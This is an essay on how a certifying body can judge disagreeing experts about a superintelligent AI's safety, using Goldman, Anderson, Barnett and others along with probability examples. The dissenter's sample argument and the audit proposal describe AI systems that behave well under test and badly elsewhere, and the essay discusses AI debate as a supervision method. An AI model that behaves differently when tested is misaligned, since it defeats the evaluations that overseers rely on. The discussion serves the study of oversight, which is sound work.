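Mathematics is a limiting case in which nobody needs to count expert opinions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results that its AI had produced, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractably hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and that she never doubted the conjecture was true, although many of her colleagues did.

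The proof comes with a version in the formal language of Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. According to Aaronson, no human appeared to have understood the proof yet. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. She described its central construction as completely new and bizarre, and told Aaronson that many of its citations were irrelevant.

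In September, the opinions of complexity theorists were among the best evidence about the conjecture for anyone outside the field. A month later, outsiders no longer needed those opinions, or an understanding of the field, to decide whether the conjecture is true. A committee that knew no complexity theory could run Lean to check the proof and have nearly as much reason to accept the result as Moshkovitz has.

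Another result in the same release answers a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, which was whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable classical source of answers. The proof shows that it could, which Aaronson says is the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

A checked proof may be far too long for any person to read. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

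Even here, people have to trust the checking software, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Specialists can confirm this without following the proof. If Kelly's lonely mathematician had a proof that passed such a check, the colleagues' verdicts would lose almost all their weight, because they were evidence of an error in the reasoning and the check would have ruled one out.

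An argument about safety is different because some of its premises are about the world. The dissenter might argue as follows:

1. The company trained the system by rewarding answers that human testers liked.
2. This kind of training sometimes produces systems that behave well under test conditions and badly elsewhere.
3. The company's tests could not have detected such a system.
4. Therefore, the company's tests do not establish that the system is safe.

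With the premises spelled out precisely, a program like Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from them. It could not confirm that they are true. The company's records might settle premise 1. Premise 2 depends on experiments with weaker systems and on a judgement about whether their results carry over to a superintelligent one, while premise 3 depends on the details of the tests. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. (The conclusion might still be true for some other reason.)

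The body can therefore settle the logic without a vote, but it still needs people who know about training and testing. It also matters what the experts vote on. Suppose that 14 of the 40 reject only premise 1, 13 reject only premise 2 and 13 reject only premise 3. Counting the dissenter, at least 27 of the 41 experts accept each premise, and all of them may agree that the premises support the conclusion, yet 40 reject the argument. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. A body that asked only for a final verdict would not learn that its experts disagreed about what was wrong with the argument.

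### What a novice cannot check

The main objection to judging the argument on its merits is that a novice can't do it. Goldman calls the ideal case "direct argumentative justification", in which a hearer becomes justified in believing a conclusion by becoming justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support it. He thinks a novice faced with two experts will find this very hard.

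A novice judging an expert's argument first has difficulty with what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the experts' field and whose truth a novice has no personal means of judging. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them, either at once or later. In the dissenter's argument, "the company tested the system for six weeks" is exoteric, while "six weeks is too short to reveal this kind of fault" is esoteric. Goldman presumes that a large share of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric.

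Some esoteric statements use technical terms that the novice has never learned. Others are in plain language, so the novice understands them but still can't tell whether they are true. The second kind may be more dangerous for a certifying body, since a member who has followed every word of an argument can easily feel qualified to judge it. A recent commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed something similar in popular cranks, whose audiences wrongly believe that they know enough to assess the arguments. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who can check only half of it may miss the flaw.

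Goldman points out that even when the premises are true, a novice is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, which is often what the experts disagree about. A novice also knows few of the facts that might undermine or rescue the argument. Lewis's economics student goes wrong about the minimum wage in this way. Goldman's solution is for the novice to compare how the experts perform in a debate, which means judging the people instead of the argument.

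A certifying body with money and time could make some esoteric claims exoteric by commissioning an experiment whose result anyone can read. To test premise 3, for instance, it could hire a team to build a system that misbehaves only outside test conditions, mix it in with ordinary systems, and see whether the company's tests find it. Laypeople couldn't design this experiment, but they could understand a report that the tests missed the faulty system nine times out of ten. Premise 2 is harder to test this way because nobody can run the experiment on a superintelligent system without first building one.

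### Why some people should distrust being convinced

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposed a radically different ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind through several more rounds.

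He escaped by reading other unorthodox historians. Different authors explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, of a change in the Earth's orbit, of a lost Ice Age civilisation or of giant waves from a meteor strike. Their theories contradicted one another, yet he found each practically proven. At least three of the four arguments must have been wrong, and he hadn't been able to tell. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would believe the professors.

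Alexander uses probability theory to argue that being convinced by an argument is no evidence for its conclusion if arguments for false conclusions seem just as convincing as arguments for true ones. Suppose a reader is convinced by 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 90% of arguments for false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so being convinced should not change what the reader believes. If the reader were convinced by only 30% of arguments for false conclusions, the ratio would be 3, and being convinced would raise a probability of 50% to 75%.

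He doesn't recommend total helplessness. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He says people who never learn this defence are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but he grants that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and make others take notice.

Members of a certifying body can test how gullible they are. Someone could give them good arguments on both sides of technical disputes that specialists have since settled, using only disputes whose outcome the members don't know, and count how often the wrong side convinces them. If they did no better than chance, they would have good reason to stop judging arguments on that kind of subject and look for other evidence.

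### Experiments with debates

Researchers who study how to supervise AI have run tests of this sort. They hope that if two AI systems argue against each other, a less knowledgeable judge can tell which is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models debate questions about stories that the models could read and the judges could not. Over several rounds, one model argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. The researchers also reversed the order of the two answers, to keep a judge's preference for the first or second answer from affecting the results.

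Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without one. When the judges were language models, accuracy rose from 48%, about chance, to 76%. (A survey, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), gives the second figure as 60%, apparently by mistake.) Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the opposite of what a reader of Alexander would expect.

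Other experiments were less encouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Readers who hadn't seen the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them, and adding a round of counterarguments didn't help. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the work on AI debates to mathematics, programming and logic. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, the results were mixed. But in every kind of task, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

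These results support Goldman's distinction. The judges in Khan's study had the skill to answer the questions but lacked the information. Anyone who can read could have answered them with the story in front of them, and a genuine quotation is an exoteric fact that the judge can use immediately. The certifying body is partly in this position, because it could demand the company's test records. But it also resembles Kenton's weaker judges, since its members might have every record and still be unable to say what the records imply about a system more capable than any before it. Alexander, too, had both sides of the debate about Velikovsky, but he changed his mind with every book because he had no independent knowledge of the ancient Near East to check them against.

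Researchers could score their judges because they knew what happened in the stories. The body would have no past verdicts on superintelligent systems to check, so it would have to assume that success on settled questions carries over to open ones. The debaters of 2024 were also far weaker than current models, and their judges had some chance of spotting a bad argument. The advantage of arguing for the truth might shrink if the debaters were much cleverer than the people judging them.

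Still, the experiments give the body a reason not to judge the dissenter's argument in isolation. People did worse when they had a single adviser, and the body is in a similar position with only one side in writing. It could ask several of the 40 to answer the argument premise by premise, let the dissenter reply, and have its own staff check every test result that either side quotes.

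## Judging rival experts by signs a layperson can check

If several of the 40 answered the dissenter premise by premise, a group of novices could see who had an answer to each point, though they might still be unable to tell which side was right. They could also find out, as Goldman suggests, where the experts trained, who pays them and what they predicted in the past.

### Who answers whom

In what Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification, a novice judges the experts by how they argue. Suppose one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never rebuts anything in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that the expert who offers them knows more about the subject and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls the rebutting expert's advantage dialectical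 superiority, by which he means more than skill at debating.

A novice can mistake debating skill for expertise. Goldman suggests that quick, smooth answers may show that an expert has already thought about the objections, but he considers this a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also good debaters.

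In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann gives an example from German television. In 2018 Germans were debating whether to ban diesel cars from cities, because EU law limits nitrogen oxide in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The German Society for Pneumology argued from a review of 400 papers that even lower concentrations harm elderly and ill people. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, replied that smokers inhale vastly more and would all be dead within months if this were true. On a talk show in January 2019, Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, while the epidemiologist who opposed him argued awkwardly and cited many studies, so Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But he had never done research on nitrogen oxide, his opponent had, and the overwhelming majority of scientific experts agreed with his opponent.

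Grundmann concludes that novices should give little weight to how experts argue. If novices only count replies, a quack can do as well as an expert, and if they try to judge the replies' quality, they need expertise. A written exchange with two weeks for each reply would remove part of the problem, because speed would no longer matter and the body could list the premises and mark which ones each side has answered.

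Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), proposes a simpler check for what she calls dialogic irrationality, which is continuing to repeat a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, a person who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils between four-legged land animals and modern whales, and the person repeats the claim. A layperson can see that this doesn't respond to the palaeontologist's evidence. If the person had said that two of the animals were reptiles, that would have been false, but it would have passed the test because it had the form of a reply.

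Anderson applies this test only where a dialogue has verifiably taken place, so the 40 experts don't fail it by saying nothing about an argument they may never have read. They would fail it if the body sent them the argument and they only repeated that the system had passed its tests.

### Credentials

Goldman treats degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as a kind of agreement among experts. He assumes that the people who award them do so when a candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and believes what they take to be the basic facts. A credential is therefore good evidence that someone has learned what the field teaches, but weaker evidence that the field is right, because teachers also pass on their mistakes.

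Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field with major prizes, and thinks the weight of a person's testimony should rise steeply from the level of active researchers upwards. The ranking helps laypeople discount inflated lists of experts. The Oregon Petition, which rejected the scientific consensus on global warming, claimed 31,072 signers in 2008, but only 3,697 claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

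Credentials are less useful for choosing between people who all have good ones. Levy points out that in long-running disputes both sides can usually find someone eminent. Frederick Seitz, who supported the campaign against climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Credentials can also outlast good judgement, as Grundmann illustrates with Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. In some fields, credentials may never have been a good guide to judgement. According to IFP, an American think tank, Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that specialists on a region were not much better than random guessing at predicting its future.

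People also judge experts partly by whether they like the experts' conclusions. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, 89% agreed that authors who called global warming a high risk were trustworthy and knowledgeable experts, but only 51% agreed when the same authors called it a low risk. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, the figures were 23% and 86%. A certifying body could guard against this by having staff rate all 41 experts' qualifications before anyone learns their verdicts.

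### Interests and bias

Goldman thinks a novice should trust one expert less than another if the novice has excellent evidence that the first is biased, no such evidence about the second, and nothing else to go on. A biased expert may still be sincere. For example, someone who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain type of lawsuit has a reputation to maintain, and this can affect what they believe.

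Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs by source of funding. They found that 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

To see how much such a gap could matter, suppose that company-funded and nonprofit-funded reports covered equally good drugs, and that the nonprofit-funded ones were always right. Out of 100 drugs, 38 would deserve an unfavourable conclusion, but company-funded reports would give one to only 5, which we can assume are among the 38. If a company-funded report avoided an unfavourable conclusion, the chance that the drug is good would rise from 62% to only about 65% (62 out of 95). An unfavourable company-funded report, however, would be conclusive. The real gap may have other causes, such as companies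 paying mostly for studies of their most promising drugs.

By the same reasoning, the certifying body should give little weight to an expert paid by the company who says "safe", but a lot to one who says "unsafe". A dissenter who may lose a job at the company by speaking deserves extra weight, while one who is selling a book about the dangers of AI or takes money from a rival company deserves less.

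A layperson who made some effort could probably find a self-interested motive on either side. The 40 may fear for their funding or their standing among colleagues, and the dissenter may enjoy the attention of being the only one. Levy notes that people who reject climate science accuse scientists of being biased by self-interest, just as scientists accuse them, and that the accusation isn't absurd. Many scientists depend on grants for their salaries, and nearly all want prestige. The usual answer is that anyone who overturned a consensus would become famous. Levy replies that overturning a major theory would take years of work and the help of other laboratories, which a dissenter would struggle to get.

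Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because they are harder for an outsider to see. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all habitually overstate how strong their evidence is. Comparing the 41 experts with one another would not reveal this, since the dissenter might do it too.

### Honesty and accountability

Anderson's tests of character go beyond conflicts of interest. She would distrust people who have faked data, quote others out of context, pick only the figures that suit them or persistently misrepresent their opponents. She also asks whether experts hold themselves accountable to others in the field. She counts it against them if they refuse without good reason to share their data, or take a claim to the press before presenting it to other experts.

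A layperson can observe how each side responds when someone finds a mistake. In 1998 and 1999, three scientists published a reconstruction of northern hemisphere temperatures over the past 1,000 years that showed a steep recent rise. After critics attacked it, the National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original scientists published corrected work with better data. Opponents of climate science ignored the investigation and the corrected work and kept alleging fraud in the 1998 paper. Anderson found all of this on Wikipedia, and she argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access could do the same.

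These signs could count against either side in the certifying body's case. If the 40 rely on test results that the company won't release, the company is avoiding accountability and the 40 are accepting its word. A dissenter who went to the newspapers first would also lose credibility.

Anderson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts agree, and then accept the consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent. She means a consensus among many researchers with different methods, kinds of evidence and ways of thinking, so agreement among forty people who have read one report doesn't obviously count.

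### Track records

Goldman rates track records highly and argues that novices can use them, even though judging an expert's earlier answers seems to require the same knowledge as judging the current one. A claim can be esoteric at one time, when only experts can judge it, and exoteric at another, when anyone can. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special way of knowing, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

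Repairs work the same way. Someone who can't say what is wrong with an air conditioner can still tell whether it runs after the technician leaves. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a success when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands. A yes-or-no verdict such as "safe" is much easier to get right by chance.

Levy points out that a visible success may prove less than it seems. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic is good at fitting them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Warnings about dangerous systems are hard to check for the same reason. If the body listens to the dissenter and refuses the release, nobody will find out whether the system would have done harm.

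Experts' records on weaker systems help only a little. Suppose that 50 such systems have all turned out harmless. An expert who called everything safe without looking would have the same perfect record as one who examined each system carefully before calling it safe. Fifty harmless releases are also compatible with a serious risk. If each release had carried a 1% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 60% chance of getting through all 50 without one. Neither the 40 nor the dissenter has any record on superintelligent systems.

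### Learning whom to trust from past accuracy

Where there are past forecasts to check, machine learning has a precise way to use them. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, applies it to Goldman's problem. The novice doesn't choose one expert. In each round every expert makes a forecast, the novice takes a weighted average of the forecasts, and then everyone learns the outcome. Each expert's loss depends on how far the forecast was from the truth. For example, an expert who gave an 80% chance to something that happened might lose 0.2. In one standard version, an expert whose past losses add up to L has this weight in the next round:

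weight = e^(−ηL)

The constant η controls how quickly an expert loses weight by being wrong.

Suppose η is 1 and the 40 experts always make identical forecasts. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, so the 40 together outweigh the dissenter 40 to 1. If each of the 40 loses 0.4 per round and the dissenter loses 0.2, the dissenter's weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of about 1.22 per round. After 19 rounds the dissenter outweighs all 40 combined.

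The method also guarantees that after T rounds with M experts, the novice's average loss exceeds the best expert's by at most an amount proportional to √(ln M / T). This is true for any sequence of outcomes, even if the experts copy one another or lie. Adding experts raises this limit only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number, but cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. The guarantee isn't much use if all the experts are bad, because it only ensures that the novice does about as well as the best of them.

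Before the first round, all the weights are equal, so the method just takes an average. If each of the 40 experts gives a 95% chance that the system is safe and the dissenter gives 5%, the result is about 93%. For an event that has never happened, the method therefore does little more than count experts.

Herrmann is cautious about using the method for decisions that affect the outcome being forecast. A city can use it to forecast hurricanes when dividing its emergency budget, because the budget doesn't affect the weather. When a decision does affect the outcome, he suggests asking each expert for one forecast per option. But only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested, and he leaves open how well this would work.

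Track records can mislead even when they are public and undisputed. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin once per round and knew exactly how well everyone had predicted so far. When the scientists adjusted their opinions towards those of the best predictors, the group became less accurate than when each relied only on their own tosses. A few had been lucky early on, and others moved closer to their mistaken opinions. After that, everyone's opinions were so similar that the records hardly distinguished good scientists from bad ones. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists ignored one another for the first 50 rounds.

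The simulation is very simple, but it gives the body another reason to collect each expert's opinion before they hear one another's. If the body planted faults to check the company's tests, it could also ask all 41 experts to predict which faults the tests would miss. Their scores would help show who understands the tests, but would be less useful for judging who understands superintelligence.

### Does using the signs take an expert?

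Levy accepts that these are good signs and that people use them. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, find close parallels between Goldman's list and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's account of how people actually assess what others tell them. But Levy objects that in a serious dispute, using the signs well requires the expertise that the novice lacks. To judge whether the 40 agree for good reasons, for example, the body would have to know how much researchers in this field ought to rely on one another, which can differ even between branches of one science.

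Levy compares laypeople who judge between experts to epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgement on questions in someone else's field. A specialist in the evolution of viruses, for example, usually can't say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its harms. If experts are unreliable outside their own fields, Levy argues, novices who judge between experts will be no better. He thinks people use the signs to extend trust they already have. People who trust the major universities will believe those who work there, and people who trust other institutions will believe someone else, even if both groups check credentials conscientiously. He advises people to trust well, but admits this advice may not be very useful.

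One possible reply is Grundmann's proposal that laypeople treat members of the scientific community as experts, unless they learn that science isn't working properly, and follow the view most members share. This may be sensible, but it looks like a case of the extended trust that Levy describes, and using a certifying body this way again means counting how many experts hold each view.

Goldman's eclipse example is a better reply. Someone who sees the sky go dark on the predicted day can confirm the prediction without already trusting any astronomer. Once some experts have proved themselves in this way, the people they train and recommend gain credibility too. Levy would answer that clear records settle disputes quickly, so the disputes that last are those with unclear records. That is a fair point about a citizen choosing between two confident experts on television, but a certifying body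 can demand forecasts, commission tests with results anyone can read, and make experts disclose their income. Levy himself wants institutions to make the signs of trustworthiness more reliable, much as trade associations and stock exchanges helped strangers do business.

A sign can also be useful without settling the dispute. If a sign is 1.5 times as common among experts who are right as among those who are wrong, seeing it raises a 50% chance that an expert is right to 60%. Levy's objection is strongest for questions that the body can't turn into a test, such as whether a whole field shares a bias.

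### Scoring the dissenter and the 40

The table applies the signs to the case as it stands, before the body has asked anyone for more information.

| Sign | The 40 | The dissenter | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of arguments | No written reply | A written argument that has not yet faced a reply | The dissenter, slightly |
| Agreement | Each has 39 colleagues on the same side | No allies | The 40, by an amount that depends on how independent they are |
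| Credentials | Probably include more leaders of the field | May equal any one of them | The 40, slightly |
| Interests | May depend on the company or on colleagues' approval | May gain attention or money by dissenting | Unknown until everyone discloses |
| Honesty and accountability | May rely on data that the company keeps private | Has put the reasons in writing | The dissenter, if the data stay private |
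| Track record | No verdicts on superintelligent systems | No verdicts on superintelligent systems | Neither |

Agreement is the only sign that could strongly favour either side. The dissenter's lead in the first row could disappear within a month if the 40 produced good replies, and would grow if they had the chance to reply and didn't.

The body shouldn't just add up the rows. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo note that Goldman gives no details on how to combine the signs, and the signs overlap. A dissenter may have few allies, few prizes and few citations all because the field dislikes them, and a body that treated these as separate evidence would count that dislike three times.

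## How much evidence correlated opinions add

Agreement is the strongest point in favour of the 40, but its weight depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing his followers. Much the same is true when a small elite forms a field's opinions and everyone else adopts them, or when four people repeat a rumour from one source. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner had proposed a method for combining opinions that gives some weight to everyone who does better than chance, so each follower of a reliable guru would count. Goldman uses probability theory to show why giving the followers this extra weight is a mistake.

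### Goldman's proof

Let H be the claim that the system is safe. X(H) means that an expert X believes H, and Y(H) means that an expert Y does. If the certifying body knows only what X believes, the likelihood ratio is:

(1) P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)

If it knows that both believe H, the ratio is:

(2) P(X(H) and Y(H) | H) / P(X(H) and Y(H) | not-H)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Ratio (2) therefore splits into two fractions:

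(3) [P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)]

The fraction on the left is ratio (1), so the fraction on the right is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to believe H once X does, whether H is true or false. Both probabilities on the right are then 1, so their fraction is 1 and (3) equals (1).

Y's agreement can fail to add evidence even if Y doesn't always follow X. Suppose X says "safe" for 80% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, and Y agrees with 70% of these verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. Both then say "safe" for 56% of safe systems and 28% of unsafe ones, which is the same 2-to-1 ratio as for X alone. Goldman calls someone like Y a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. For instance, if Y agreed with 90% of X's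 correct "safe" verdicts and 45% of the mistaken ones, Y's agreement would double the odds of safety a second time.

Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have separate access to the facts, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a different experiment. Or Y may start from what X says but check it critically, listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections X never considered, and agreeing only after finding that the objections fail. In both cases Y could have noticed a mistake X missed. So one of the 40 who tried hard to find fault with the company's test report adds something, even without running any tests.

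A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders than evolutionary scientists do on theirs. He says that a novice who knew how each side forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists, even if they outnumbered the scientists.

### Followers who choose their leader well

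Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that the argument assumes the probabilities stay fixed as the novice hears more opinions. But these probabilities measure what it is reasonable for the novice to believe, and learning that Y trusts X can change what the novice should think of X. For example, people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record all repeat the forecast of rain, a newcomer has more reason to take an umbrella.

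Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now* with the same title, finds this argument persuasive: even if most climate scientists accepted the findings of a few colleagues, they would know which colleagues to believe, so their agreement would still give laypeople a reason to accept that humans are changing the climate.

A calculation shows how much such followers can change the certifying body's estimate. Suppose the body thinks the company's test team is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the body starts at even odds that the system is safe, the team's verdict of "safe" raises that probability to 65%. Outside experts then repeat the verdict without looking at the system, only because they trust the team. Each expert independently has a 90% chance of trusting a good team and a 30% chance of trusting a useless one.

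| Outside experts who repeat the team's verdict | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 72.5% |
| 3 | 79% |
| Any larger number | never above 80% |

These followers add evidence, as Coady says, but only about the team. No number of them can make the verdict worth more than it would be if the body knew that the team was good. The example also fits Goldman's formula. Outsiders follow good teams, and a correct verdict is more likely to have come from a good team, so from the body's point of view outsiders are more likely to follow when the team is right. They would be non-discriminating reflectors if the body already knew how good the team was.

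Coady makes a similar case for rumours. People tend not to pass on stories they find implausible, so he thinks a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra disagrees, because a false story that fits a group's prejudices will also seem plausible to its members. For example, the claim that Jews murdered Christian children spread widely in medieval Europe. Workplace rumours, however, tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. Employees care whether such rumours are true, several know something relevant, and they know which colleagues are unreliable. AI researchers may be in a similar position when they discuss published experiments, but probably not when only one company has seen the data.

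### Copying in a logic exam

Jennifer Lackey questioned in 2013 whether any notion of dependence can do what Goldman and others want. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, presents her argument with the example of a logic exam. A student who can't solve a problem looks at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Beth and Chad have one answer and Anna has the opposite one. If the student saw Chad copy from Beth, Chad's answer seems not to count.

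Lackey thinks this depends on how Chad copied Beth. If he considered whether she is reliable, watched for signs that she was wrong and compared her answer with what he already knew, Lackey calls his dependence autonomous. She argues that his agreement then adds some support for Beth's answer, even if his belief rests entirely on hers. If Chad just parroted Beth, his way of forming beliefs was irrational, so he wasn't her equal on the question and his opinion had little value to begin with. Either way, Lackey sees no need for a rule that dependent opinions add nothing.

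Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is rational and nobody copies. Two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it walks, are each right 90% of the time. Dawn applies the head method to a chicken and concludes that it is female. Millions of people apply the walking method to the same chicken and conclude that it is male. No one ever misapplies either method. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because two equally good methods have given different results. Without Dawn's result, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or millions had used the walking method.

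These people may never have met, so their opinions can be dependent without one having caused another. Barnett proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the set-up could have been certain in advance that the first would follow from the second. This also explains what is right in Lackey's argument. If the student doesn't know whether Chad trusts Beth, seeing him adopt her answer suggests that he does, which is evidence in her favour. But if the student already knows that Chad trusts her, seeing him copy the answer adds nothing, because his trust would be just as good a reason to believe Beth if he were ill and missed the exam.

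An opinion can add no evidence even when it isn't fully predictable. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and copies her otherwise. Chad is still right more often than not, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Goldman's ratio also covers this case, because Chad is as likely to match Beth when she is wrong as when she is right. An opinion can also depend on a whole group. If Dawn always asks three friends and adopts the most popular answer, she may be more reliable than any of them, but she adds nothing for someone who has already heard all three. The body should be careful with a distinguished expert who is usually right because they ask around before answering.

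### Between copying and independence

Most experts are only partly independent of one another. Barnett supposes that Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six. If they work independently, the chance is 25/36 that both are right and 1/36 that both are wrong, so an answer they share is about 96% likely to be correct. The table adds a case in which Chad copies Beth's answer but checks it, catches half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer.

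| How Chad's answer relates to Beth's | Probability that their shared answer is correct |
|---|---|
| He always copies it | 83% |
| He copies it but catches half of her mistakes | 91% |
| He works independently | 96% |
| They never make a mistake on the same question | 100% |

The bottom row is possible even though each of them is wrong one time in six. Both are right on two thirds of the questions, and exactly one is right on the remaining third. It is unrealistic for two people's mistakes never to overlap, but Barnett is almost certain that milder versions of this pattern occur, for example when two people's strengths lie in different areas. He adds that these may be rarer than cases in which people tend to share mistakes. A panel of experts with different weaknesses can therefore be better than one whose members are strictly independent.

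Two people may also be dependent on one question but not on another. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth only when she notes that she is 90% sure, her highest level of confidence, and otherwise works out the answer himself. His agreement adds no evidence on the questions she is most sure of, but it adds some on the rest. The certifying body therefore has to ask how each adviser reached this particular verdict, rather than label two of them "independent" once and for all.

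Another of Barnett's examples resembles the body's situation. Beth has come up with an argument and persuaded Chad, while Anna has a different argument that she hasn't yet tried on anyone. Chad's support is strong evidence for Beth's argument if he would probably have rejected a bad one, but very weak evidence if Beth is so charismatic that she would have convinced him anyway. If the 40 have not read the dissenter's argument, the dissenter is in Anna's position. Their acceptance of the company's case for safety is then evidence for it only to the extent that they would have rejected a bad case.

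### Does autonomy make agreement more reliable?

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén tries to prove that agreement is better evidence when experts think for themselves. He calls experts autonomous to the extent that other experts' opinions don't directly influence the opinions they give. Autonomous experts may still learn from one another's evidence and arguments, and they can take account of their colleagues' opinions in private, as with Lewis's two estimates.

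Dellsén measures dependence by dividing the probability that all members of a group accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. Independent experts score 1, and experts who tend to accept claims together score more. He then compares two groups of the same size, one with a lower score than the other, and makes two assumptions to keep the comparison fair:

- each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the claim;
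- if the claim is true, both groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously.

The result follows in two steps. Since the individual probabilities match, the group with the lower score must be less likely overall to be unanimous. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a claim is true, given that a group accepts it unanimously, is:

P(H) × P(all accept | H) / P(all accept)

The numerator is the same for both groups, but the denominator is smaller for the more autonomous group, so that group's agreement is better evidence.

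Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but argues that the comparison is unfair. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall, so if it doesn't agree more often on truths, all its extra agreement must be on falsehoods. The second assumption therefore presupposes most of the conclusion. The result reverses if we instead assume that the groups are equally likely to agree on a falsehood.

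Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe, an autonomous group unanimously calls it safe 20% of the time, and a less autonomous group does so 25% of the time.

| Assumption | Group | Unanimous "safe" if the system is safe | Unanimous "safe" if it is unsafe | Probability of safety after a unanimous "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agreement on truth | Autonomous | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Equal agreement on truth | Less autonomous | 30% | 20% | 60% |
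| Equal agreement on falsehood | Autonomous | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Equal agreement on falsehood | Less autonomous | 40% | 10% | 80% |

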